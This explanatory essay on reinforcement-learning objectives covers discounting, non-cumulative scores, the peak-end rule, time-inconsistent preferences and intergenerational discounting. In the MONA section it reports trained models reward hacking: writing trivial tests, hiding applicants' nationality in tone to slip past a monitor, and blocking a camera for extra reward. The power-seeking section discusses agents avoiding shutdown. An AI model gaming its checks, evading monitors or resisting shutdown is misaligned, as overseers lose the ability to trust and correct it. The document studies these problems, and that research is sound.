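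where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the payoff for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ is the state that follows. If the result is uncertain, the agent uses the expected value of the part in brackets. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It breaks a long plan into single steps. The agent can work out the values of the final states first, then those of the states just before them, and so on back to the start. It never has to compare whole histories.

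If an agent goes by its highest payoff, its best choice can depend on the payoffs it has already received. Suppose its last choice is between a certain 6 and a coin flip for 9 or 0. If its best payoff so far is 0, the certain option gives it a score of 6 and the coin flip an expected score of 4.5, so it takes the 6. If its best payoff so far is 8, the certain option leaves its score at 8. The coin flip either raises its score to 9 or leaves it at 8, for an expected score of 8.5, so it flips the coin. An agent that adds up its payoffs takes the 6 in both cases.

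The past matters here only because the coin flip is uncertain. If the agent knew the payoff of every action, it could always choose the future with the highest single payoff. A high enough earlier payoff might make the choice unimportant, but it could never make another future better. This is why some methods of planning for the highest single payoff work only when no chance is involved.

### Adding a memory

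Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) solve this problem in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* by adding a memory to the state and replacing each payoff with the change it makes to the score so far. If the score is the highest payoff, the memory is the best payoff so far, and the new payoff is the amount by which the agent beats it, or 0 if it doesn't. Plan R's payoffs of 9, 3, 1 and 1 then become 9, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 9, its highest payoff. If the score is the lowest payoff, they become 9, −6, −2 and 0, which add up to 1.

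Each new payoff is the change in the score at that step, so the payoffs always add up to the final score. Nägele and colleagues prove that any policy has the same expected score in both versions of the problem. A program designed to maximise a sum can therefore find the best policy for the original score.

They show why the memory matters with a problem that has two steps. The agent goes by its lowest payoff, and the first payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second step, it can choose a safe action that pays 0, or a risky one that pays 1 with a probability of 90% and −2 otherwise. The expected scores are:

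| First payoff | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The agent should take the risky action after a 1 and the safe action after a −1, which gives an average of −0.15. An agent that can't remember the first payoff has to treat both cases alike. If it always took the risky action, it would average −0.2. A method published by Cui and Yu in 2023 chooses the safe action and averages −0.5.

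The amount of memory an agent needs depends on which score it uses. It can track the highest or lowest payoff by storing one number. To track the average, it stores the total so far and the number of steps. As Tang and colleagues point out, an agent can't keep track of the exact median in a memory of fixed size. It would have to store a growing record of its payoffs.

An endless history causes a different problem, because there is no final step at which the score is complete. *Utility versus Reward function* sets each payoff to the change in the agent's expected score, assuming the agent follows some fixed policy from then on. This always works for histories with a known last step. But suppose an endless history scores 1 if the agent never presses a button and 0 if it ever does. If the fixed policy is to press the button, the expected score is 0 at every point, so every payoff is 0. An agent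 that followed these payoffs would have no reason to avoid the button, even though never pressing it would score 1.

We could fix this example by assuming a policy of never pressing the button, but such a fix isn't always available. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charging station forever. Whether it meets this goal doesn't depend on its first thousand steps, or its first million, so no finite part of its history earns any of the score.

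### What learning programs do with other scores

Tang and colleagues work with future payoffs instead of past ones. The highest payoff from now on is the larger of the next payoff and the highest one after that, so it has a step-by-step equation much like the one for sums. They derive similar equations for the lowest payoff, the average and several other scores, without changing the state or the payoffs.

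But when results are uncertain, the order of averaging and taking the maximum matters. If an agent flips a coin for 10 or 0 at each of two steps, each payoff has an expected value of 5, so the highest expected payoff is 5. The expected highest payoff is 7.5, because the agent has a 75% chance of getting at least one 10. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2006 method treated the two quantities as the same. They leave a full treatment of uncertainty in their own approach to later work.

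One experiment compared five scores in a simulation where a program learns to land a spacecraft on the moon. A program that maximised the discounted sum of its payoffs learned to land smoothly without wasting fuel. One that maximised its highest payoff fired its engines aggressively and risked hard landings, while one that maximised its lowest payoff came down cautiously. Adding the highest payoff to the sum made little difference. The fifth program maximised the sum minus the variance of its payoffs, and it stayed in the air until the run ended. Good and bad landings both bring a payoff far from the others, so the program avoided landing. Subtracting the variance was probably meant to make it fly more steadily, but the result shows that a sensible-looking score can reward not doing the task.

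Nägele and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to compare a penalty for the craft's top speed with a penalty for speed at every step, which is easier to add up. The program with the top-speed penalty consistently found a better balance between a low top speed and a good landing.

In another test, programs had 20 moves to simplify diagrams of quantum processes. If each move is rewarded for how much it shrinks the diagram, the rewards add up to the total reduction from the first diagram to the last. A program that enlarges the diagram and can't shrink it again gets a lower total than if it had left the diagram alone. Nägele and colleagues scored programs by the smallest diagram they found at any point, so a failed attempt didn't undo earlier progress. The program that maximised the sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach its best performance as the one that was scored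 by its smallest diagram.

The same change improved average performance during training by 3% to 62% in five tasks that involved preparing quantum states, but made almost no difference in five that involved finding error-correcting codes. Learning was slow at first when histories were many hundreds of steps long. A program that makes things worse from the start may get no payoff for almost the whole history, so it has little to learn from.

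Both groups also trained programs to invest in 11 sectors of the American stock market. The score was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it favours steady gains. This ratio isn't a sum, and earlier programs maximised a sum that approximated it. In Nägele and colleagues' experiment, maximising the exact ratio gave a higher score in the training years (13.33 against 10.51), but the advantage disappeared in later years, when the programs scored 0.51 and 0.53.

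Tang and colleagues report test scores of 1.12 for their method, 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the approximation. But they ran each method only five times, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.79 to 1.22, so the ranking could easily be due to luck.

An agent can also add up payoffs within each attempt at a task but count only its best attempt. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) discusses objectives of this type. Suppose a safe option always gives 5, and a risky one gives 10 with a probability of 30% and otherwise nothing. With one attempt, the agent should choose the safe option. With three, choosing the safe option every time gives a best result of 5, choosing the risky one every time gives 6.57 on average, and choosing the safe option once and the risky one twice gives 7.55 on average. The agent therefore has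 a reason to try different things, even without a separate reward for variety.

All these methods need enough information to connect the score with the agent's actions. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* shows that some scoring rules may require an unmanageable amount of data if a program learns only from recorded histories and sees only the final score of each.

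### Scores that depend on a total

An agent's score can depend on the sum of its payoffs without being that sum. For example, a lunar rover might score 1 if it reaches its target while keeping its total energy use within a limit, and 0 if it doesn't. Two rovers in the same place may need different routes if one has already used more energy, so Koenig and colleagues include the energy used so far in the state.

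There is an exception. Suppose an agent's utility for a total of *w* is −0.5^*w*, which makes it averse to risk. If it already has *x* and then collects *y*, its utility is

−0.5^(*x* + *y*) = 0.5^*x* × (−0.5^*y*)

The past multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their ranking. According to Koenig and colleagues, exponential functions are the only non-linear ones with this property. These functions describe people less well, since people usually become less cautious as they grow richer, and they can't represent a strict limit like the rover's.

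When the agent applies the score also matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes an employer who assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in one day or 400 in a month. If we ignore random variation, giving the most toxic task to the most skilled worker every day exposes her to 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold. Over 30 days, her exposure adds up to 525, well above the monthly threshold.

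A program based only on daily harm largely kept the workers in the tasks that matched their skills. Another, based on each month's total, rotated them and kept everyone near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. A program that applied the score to average monthly doses protected the two more skilled workers and overexposed the third. A program that combined all three views did the same, and Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the employer needs more workers or better protection. The example shows that the timing of the score can matter, but each program also used a different learning method, which may explain some of the differences.

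*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers non-linear scores more generally. Learning methods based on the Bellman equation may not work for these scores, but a program can still adjust its policy directly in whatever direction raises the score. Researchers have studied the theory of such direct methods closely but tested them less on large problems.

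### When more pain gives a better score

People don't always judge an experience by adding up its moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment with 32 male students. In one trial, they held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. By the end it was still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

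The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose it. The students rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 during the trials. The average rating after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by about 2.7 during the longer trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial.

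These choices fit the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In an earlier study, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8 worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second has the higher sum, 19 against 15. The average of the worst and last ratings, however, is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second.

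Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) contrast this with temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to an experience should make it worse and adding pleasure should make it better. A sum over time satisfies this principle, but the peak-end rule violates it whenever adding a milder ending to a painful experience lowers the average of the peak and the end.

Kahneman and colleagues think the students made a mistake. Most students could tell afterwards that the longer trial had lasted at least as long as the other, but they gave this little weight. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt, though they didn't test it, that the students would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel. An agent that pursued a good peak-end score would refuse the towel, because the milder ending would improve its score. If Kahneman and colleagues are right, the rule describes how people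 judge their memories, not what they want during the experience.

The rule should also apply to pleasure. Someone who judged plan R by its peak and end would score it 5, the average of 9 and 1. She would score the first payoff alone 9, so adding three more pleasant moments would lower her score. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) tested a similar prediction, that people would be less satisfied with a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than with the first gift alone. Three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 found no such effect in any age group.

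*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a strong correlation, 0.58, between peak-end scores and people's later judgments. The length of the experience had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgments about as well. So there is good evidence that people largely ignore duration, but less evidence that they use the peak and the end instead of an average. An average can also violate temporal monotonicity. The average of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, and adding a 4 lowers it to 4.75.

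Results from daily life are mixed. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people and found that peaks and endings had an outsized influence on later judgments of well-being, though this depended on the question's wording. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes earlier research in which the duration-weighted average best predicted how people rated a whole day, while the ending hardly mattered. It also cites evidence that the peak-end pattern weakens when people wait several weeks before judging.

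A better memory of an experience can have benefits of its own. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For some patients, doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument still at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. If returning helps doctors find a disease early, the extra discomfort may be worth it even if payoffs are added up, provided the total includes the patient's later health. Armitage still objects to prolonging a procedure without telling the patient, who may not agree to more pain now for a better memory later.

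## When does an agent that discounts wait for a later reward?

An agent that maximises a discounted sum gives later payoffs some weight whenever the discount factor γ is above 0, but less with each step of delay. Whether it waits depends on γ, the length of the delay and how much larger the later payoff is.

### The thresholds

Suppose an agent can have a payoff of 1 now or a payoff of 3 after ten steps. The later payoff is worth 3γ¹⁰ to it now, so it waits if

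3γ¹⁰ > 1

The agent therefore waits only if γ exceeds (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896. With γ = 0.9, the later payoff is worth 1.05 and the agent waits. With γ = 0.89, it is worth 0.94 and the agent takes the immediate payoff of 1. In general, the agent prefers a payoff of *R* after *n* steps to a smaller payoff of *r* now if γ is greater than (*r*/*R*)^(1/*n*). This threshold gets closer to 1 as the delay grows. If the payoff of 3 came after 100 steps, the threshold would be about 0.989.

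Now suppose the choice is between a single payoff of 20 now and a payoff of 1 at every step from now on. The second option is worth

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which exceeds 20 only if γ exceeds 0.95. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the endless income at 10 and takes the 20, even though the income would have paid more in total after 21 steps.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is often called the agent's effective horizon. It is the total weight the agent gives to all steps, with the present step weighted 1. With γ = 0.95 the total is 20, the same as for an agent that counts the first 20 steps in full and ignores the rest.

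Rewards beyond the horizon still count, however. With γ = 0.95, the first 20 steps carry only 64% of the weight, and by a formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it takes 90 steps to cover 99%. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) measures the horizon by the point at which half the weight is used up, about 14 steps, and concludes that such an agent won't plan more than 10 to 20 steps ahead. But a large enough payoff can still outweigh the delay. A payoff of 170 a hundred steps away beats a payoff of 1 now.

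For any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter's example is that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

We can also read γ as the chance of surviving each step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions this justification for discounting. Suppose an agent cares equally about all payoffs it lives to receive, but has a 5% chance of dying after each step. Its chance of living to receive a payoff *n* steps from now is 0.95ⁿ, so its expected total is the discounted sum with γ = 0.95. Its expected lifetime is 20 steps, which is also its effective horizon.

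An agent that discounts because of risk and one that simply cares less about later rewards make the same choices while the risk is fixed, but their choices can differ when the risk can change. Suppose both get a reward of 1 at every step. The first has a 5% risk of breaking down at each step, and it can give up 30 units of reward for a repair that cuts the risk to 1%. This raises the value of its future from 20 to 100, so the repair is worthwhile. The second discounts with γ = 0.95 but has no risk of breaking down, so it gains nothing from the repair.

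### Myopic agents

A myopic agent with γ = 0 has an effective horizon of a single step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train AI systems this way to prevent reward hacking, in which a program earns a high payoff by doing something its designers didn't want. In some hacks, an early action brings little by itself but makes a large, undeserved payoff possible later. If each action is trained only on its own immediate payoff, training gives the program no reason to take that early action.

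A program trained this way might also fail to do useful things that take time. The overseer therefore adds to each payoff a score for how much the action seems likely to help later on. The program can then learn to act for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. (MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".)

Farquhar and colleagues compared myopic training with ordinary training in three settings, using the same payoffs for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The payoff for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high payoff but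 did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopically trained model earned a lower payoff but did better on those tests.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor hardly ever penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The myopically trained model scored about as high as a model could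 without using nationality, and its score barely changed when the nationalities did.

The third setting was a small grid where a program had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box in the hole. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and got a reward for a second box as well, while a program with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's scores less accurate, the program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task. But even with very inaccurate scores, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for blocking the camera.

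The overseer's score must not depend on what actually happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model then learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the hack returned.

The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It sacrifices good plans that the overseer can't appreciate, like the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. Training with γ = 0 removes one reason for a program to plan ahead, but the program may still learn to do so. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

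### Waiting forever

At the other extreme, an agent that doesn't discount at all may wait forever. Suppose it can collect a payoff once, and the payoff is *n* if it collects at step *n*. Waiting one more step always increases the payoff, so the agent never collects and gets nothing. No policy is best, since every plan to collect is worse than a plan to collect later. A known deadline would solve the problem, because the agent would then collect at the last possible step.

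With γ = 0.9, the payoff at step *n* is worth *n* × 0.9ⁿ. Waiting from step *n* to step *n* + 1 multiplies this value by 0.9 × (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is greater than 1 before step 9, exactly 1 at step 9, and less than 1 after it. The agent therefore does equally well by collecting at step 9 or step 10, where the value peaks at about 3.49.

An undiscounted agent can wait forever even if the payoff has an upper limit. In a similar example from Hutter, the payoff at step *k* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which never reaches 1. An agent that wants the highest total gains a little from each delay, so it keeps waiting.

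### Average payoff and Blackwell optimality

Another way to score an endless history without discounting is to take its long-run average payoff. This score is finite when payoffs stay within fixed limits and their running average converges. An agent that maximises the average prefers a payoff of 1 at every step to a single payoff of 20, because the first averages 1 and the second averages 0.

But the rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect the long-run average. An agent that gets nothing for a million steps and then 1 at every step has an average of 1, and so does an agent that gets 1 from the start. An agent that maximises the average is therefore willing to wait any length of time for a permanent improvement, but has no reason to reach it sooner.

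Blackwell optimality, a stricter standard named after the mathematician David Blackwell, removes many of these ties. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises the discounted sum for every γ from some value up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy also maximises the average, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy that maximises the average may not be Blackwell optimal. If the agent can get the improvement now or after a million steps, only getting it now is Blackwell optimal.

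*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that γ has a threshold whenever there are finitely many states and actions, and the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If γ is above this threshold, every policy that maximises the discounted sum is Blackwell optimal. In the choice between a single 20 and 1 at every step, the threshold is 0.95, and every γ above it leads to the same choice.

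Setting γ as close to 1 as possible can cause errors in practice. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that with limited numerical precision, a program may find a policy with the best average reward but fail to distinguish it from a better policy with the same average. Suppose γ is 0.999999. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1,000,000, and the same rewards with an extra 2 at the start are worth 1,000,002. A program that keeps only six significant digits rounds both to 1,000,000, so it can't rank the second above the first.

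The agent that can collect a reward of *n* at step *n* has no such threshold, because it can be in infinitely many situations. The best time to collect is around step 9 if γ is 0.9, step 99 if γ is 0.99, and step 999 if γ is 0.999. No single policy is best for every γ near 1, so none is Blackwell optimal.

### Keeping options open

An agent that cares about later payoffs also has a reason to protect its ability to get them. Suppose it can shut down for good or enter a room at spot A. From A, it can stay there or move permanently to B or C. Shutdown and the three spots have payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, so there are 24 possible arrangements.

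If γ is 0, the agent compares shutting down only with spot A, so it enters the room in half of the arrangements. If γ is above 2/3, it shuts down only when shutting down has the highest payoff, so it enters the room in three quarters of the arrangements. It may then accept a low payoff at A to reach a better spot later.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider every way of reassigning the same payoffs to different states, and count how many make each action optimal. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, with only the states relabelled. If the agent can't reach either set of futures another way, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements as the second. This is true for every γ, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

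Their results for agents that maximise average payoff apply more widely, because they depend only on the states where an agent can end up. Such an agent tends not to settle in any particular state when it could stay in others. Since a shut-down agent can't leave its state, avoiding shutdown is best under most arrangements of payoffs. The same is true of dying in the video game Pac-Man, even if we replace the usual scores with arbitrary ones.

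Turner and colleagues prove less for γ near 1. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of payoffs. If an action gives more power at γ = 1, it also does so at values of γ close enough to 1. They leave open how often such an action is optimal, and only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The Blackwell threshold partly fills this gap, because for any one set of payoffs in a finite environment, an agent with γ above the threshold also maximises its average payoff over time. It therefore avoids shutdown whenever maximising that average requires it, but the threshold depends on the payoffs.

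*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that short-sighted agents might instead tend to gain power they can use soon. So a low γ limits how long an agent will wait to use its options, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes what such theorems imply about real AI systems. He objects that designers don't choose payoffs by shuffling them at random. For example, a person might be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four acts, most arrangements would rank some other act above helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

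Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In the room example, if Dreamland has nine states and all twelve payoffs differ, an agent that maximises its average payoff enters Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements. If we accept this prediction, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if we think a sensible agent would see Dreamland as just another form of shutdown, then counting states isn't a good guide to what agents do.

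Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is far from taking power over humanity, which would need a separate argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to other leading arguments that agents with many different goals would seek power, and finds none strong enough to support fears of human disempowerment.

These objections don't invalidate the mathematics. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to choose good payoffs, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems show how patience can make options valuable, but not how likely a real system is to have payoffs that make it resist shutdown.

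### Plans that the agent abandons

So far, each step of delay has multiplied a payoff's weight by the same γ. An agent can also use weights that fall quickly at first and more slowly later, such as 1/(1 + *t*) for a delay of *t* days. Economists and psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Under it, an agent may plan to wait and then change its mind, as in an example from Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The choice is between $70 on day 7 and $80 on day 8:

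| Seen from | Value of $70 on day 7 | Value of $80 on day 8 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 70/8 = 8.75 | 80/9 = 8.89 | $80 |
| Day 1 | 70/7 = 10 | 80/8 = 10 | indifferent |
| Day 7 | 70/1 = 70 | 80/2 = 40 | $70 |

On day 0, the extra day lowers the weight only from 1/8 to 1/9. On day 7, it cuts the weight in half. An agent that multiplies a reward's value by γ for each day of delay never changes its mind about this choice. It always prefers the $80 if γ is above 7/8 and the $70 if γ is below 7/8.

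Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* suggests that something like hyperbolic discounting may be a mental shortcut for combining a constant discount factor with the risk of dying.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if weights depend only on the delay, plans are consistent only when the agent discounts at a constant rate. Suppose time comes in steps, and let *w*(*n*) be the weight of a payoff *n* steps away. For payoffs *n* and *n* + 1 steps away, the ratio of the weights is *w*(*n* + 1)/*w*(*n*). One step later, the same payoffs are *n* − 1 and *n* steps away, and the ratio is *w*(*n*)/*w*(*n* − 1). If these ratios differed, we could choose a pair of payoffs that the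 agent ranks one way now and the other way a step later. Consistency therefore requires all the ratios to equal the same number γ, which gives *w*(*n*) = γⁿ*w*(0).

An agent with inconsistent preferences may be naive and assume it will follow its present plan, or sophisticated and predict that it won't. Suppose someone plans to eat at a salad bar, and the shortest route passes a donut shop. A naive person may take that route and give in to the donuts, while a sophisticated one may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

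Strotz also describes precommitment, in which a person gives up future options so that she can't abandon her plan. He chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. A person who can't precommit can at best choose among the plans she will actually follow. A naive person may put off an unpleasant task forever. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who always finds it better to quit later and so never quits.

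Even an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps can put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that counts only the present step and the next, giving both full weight. It can collect a reward only once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Because the reward is always larger at the next step, the agent keeps waiting and never collects it. An agent that discounts by γ = 0.9 per step would collect 3/4 at the third step. Many game-playing programs look ahead a fixed number of moves, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in practice because most games don't reward endless delay.

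Strotz's result assumes that weight depends on delay alone. A person may instead give a date extra weight because of what happens on it, such as a birthday, and this doesn't make her plans inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose weights can change as they age. Let *d*(*k*, *t*) be the weight that an agent at step *k* gives to a payoff at step *t*. Its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each *k*, there is a number α(*k*) such that

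*d*(*k*, *t*) = α(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onward

The agent can rescale all the remaining weights and stay consistent, as long as their ratios don't change. For example, an agent that counts every payoff up to step 100 and ignores later ones is consistent because its horizon is fixed, but an agent that counts only the present step and the next is inconsistent because its horizon moves.

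We can make even the hyperbolic curve consistent by attaching the weights to dates. If a payoff on day *t* always has a weight of 1/(1 + *t*), whatever day it is now, then on day 7 the $80 is still worth more than the $70, by 8.89 to 8.75. Hutter considers weights of roughly 1/*t*². At step *t*, half of the agent's remaining weight lies within about the next *t* steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but its plans stay consistent.

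Small inconsistencies in how an agent discounts do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the agent's loss, measured by its original discount weights, when those weights change slightly over time. Rounding errors in γ therefore don't lead to endless delay.

### Is it wrong to discount for delay?

An agent can keep to its plans with γ = 0.5 or γ = 0.99, so consistency doesn't determine what γ should be. The choice of γ is more contentious when the later payoffs go to other people. If a government discounts well-being at 3% a year, one person's suffering today counts as much as the same suffering of about 19 people a century from now.

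Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount enjoyment merely because it comes later, and attributed the practice to a weak imagination. His objection doesn't rule out discounting money, since an extra pound may do less good for someone who is richer by the time she gets it.

Ramsey asked how much a nation should save if it counts all generations equally and expects to last forever. He concluded that the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment gained from spending one more pound, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest attainable enjoyment, which he called bliss. In one example, bliss is 8 and a family has an income of £500. If the family spends £200, its enjoyment is 3 and an extra pound of spending would add about 1/60. The gap is 5, so it should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that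 this is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

One defence of discounting is that weighting all generations equally would require too much of people now. If each generation can turn a small sacrifice into a larger gain for later ones, and many generations will follow, the total gain can justify very large sacrifices. But we could also avoid this conclusion without discounting for delay, by limiting how much morality requires anyone to give up, or by giving more weight to those who are worse off, which would favour earlier generations if later ones will be richer.

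A better reason to give later benefits less weight is the risk that future people won't exist, or that a disaster will destroy what we save for them. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes the most serious factor that the theory left out. But this justifies a discount only as large as the risk, so a safe benefit in a hundred years would count in full.

Discounting one's own future may simply be a preference. Strotz compares a person over time to an endless series of individuals. On that view, she may care less about her distant future selves, much as she cares less about strangers than about friends. This seems a reasonable defence of one person's impatience, but it doesn't show that a government may treat people as less important because they are born later. Even if we owe more to our children than to strangers, that is because of our relationship to them, and we could also owe less to distant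 relatives who are alive today.

Ramsey also saw that a government with a varying discount rate would disagree with its successors. If people in 1928 used a higher rate for the first fifty years than for later ones, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 following the same rule would use the higher one. Strotz later analysed this inconsistency.

### Ranking endless streams without discounting

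The hardest problem for equal weights is that undiscounted totals may be infinite. Payoffs of 1 per step and 2 per step both add up to infinity, although the second is clearly better. Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far enjoyment falls short of bliss. If enjoyment approaches bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best policy minimizes it. Strotz objected that equal weights make no sense for dividing a limited stock of goods among endlessly many generations, because each equal share would be zero.

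Treating all time steps equally can conflict with the idea that more is better. Suppose stream A pays 1 at every fourth step and stream B pays 1 at every second step, with 0 at all other steps. B pays whenever A does, and at other times too, so it should rank higher. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn A into B by reordering its payoffs, and the two must rank equally if order makes no difference.

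We can avoid this conflict by requiring only that swapping the payoffs of two generations makes no difference. But in 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a proof that even this weaker form of equality is incompatible with two other conditions. One is that a stream ranks higher if some generation gains and none loses. The other is continuity, which prevents a strict ranking from reversing when every generation's payoff changes by a small enough amount. A discounted sum with γ between 0 and 1 satisfies these two conditions for payoffs within fixed limits, but not the equality requirement.

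Another approach is to compare running totals and prefer the stream that eventually stays ahead. This ranks 2 at every step above 1 at every step, and 1 at every step above a single 20. But it leaves some pairs unranked:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Payoffs of D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
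| Running total of D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the pattern continues, the lead changes at every step, so the ranking is incomplete. With any γ between 0 and 1, C ranks higher because its discounted sum is larger by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This difference is about 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

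## When can a preference be written as a sum of payoffs?

Suppose someone who likes variety is planning two meals, each of which can be A or B. She prefers AB (A first, then B) to AA, and she prefers BA to BB. A utility function can represent this easily, for example by giving 1 to AB and BA and 0 to AA and BB. But no fixed payoff for each meal can. Let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the payoffs and γ a discount factor above 0. She prefers AB to AA only if

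*r*(A) + γ*r*(B) > *r*(A) + γ*r*(A)

which requires B to pay more than A. She prefers BA to BB only if

*r*(B) + γ*r*(A) > *r*(B) + γ*r*(B)

which requires A to pay more than B. A different γ doesn't help. Neither does a separate set of payoffs for the second meal, because B would still have to pay more than A after one first meal and less after the other.

The usual fix is to let the payoff depend on the previous meal as well. If a meal's payoff is 1 when it differs from the one before and 0 otherwise, AB and BA have higher totals than AA and BB. The agent then has to remember its last meal to plan the next. With ten dishes, the list of payoffs grows from 10 entries to 100. If the agent doesn't want any dish twice in a week, the payoff for tonight's dinner depends on the last six dinners, which ten dishes can fill in a million ways.

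### Separability and stationarity

*Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, describes an outcome as a list of items and examines when its value is the sum of the items' values. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two lists that differ in only one position never depends on what is in the other positions. The diner's preferences are not weakly separable, because her ranking of A and B for the second meal depends on the first.

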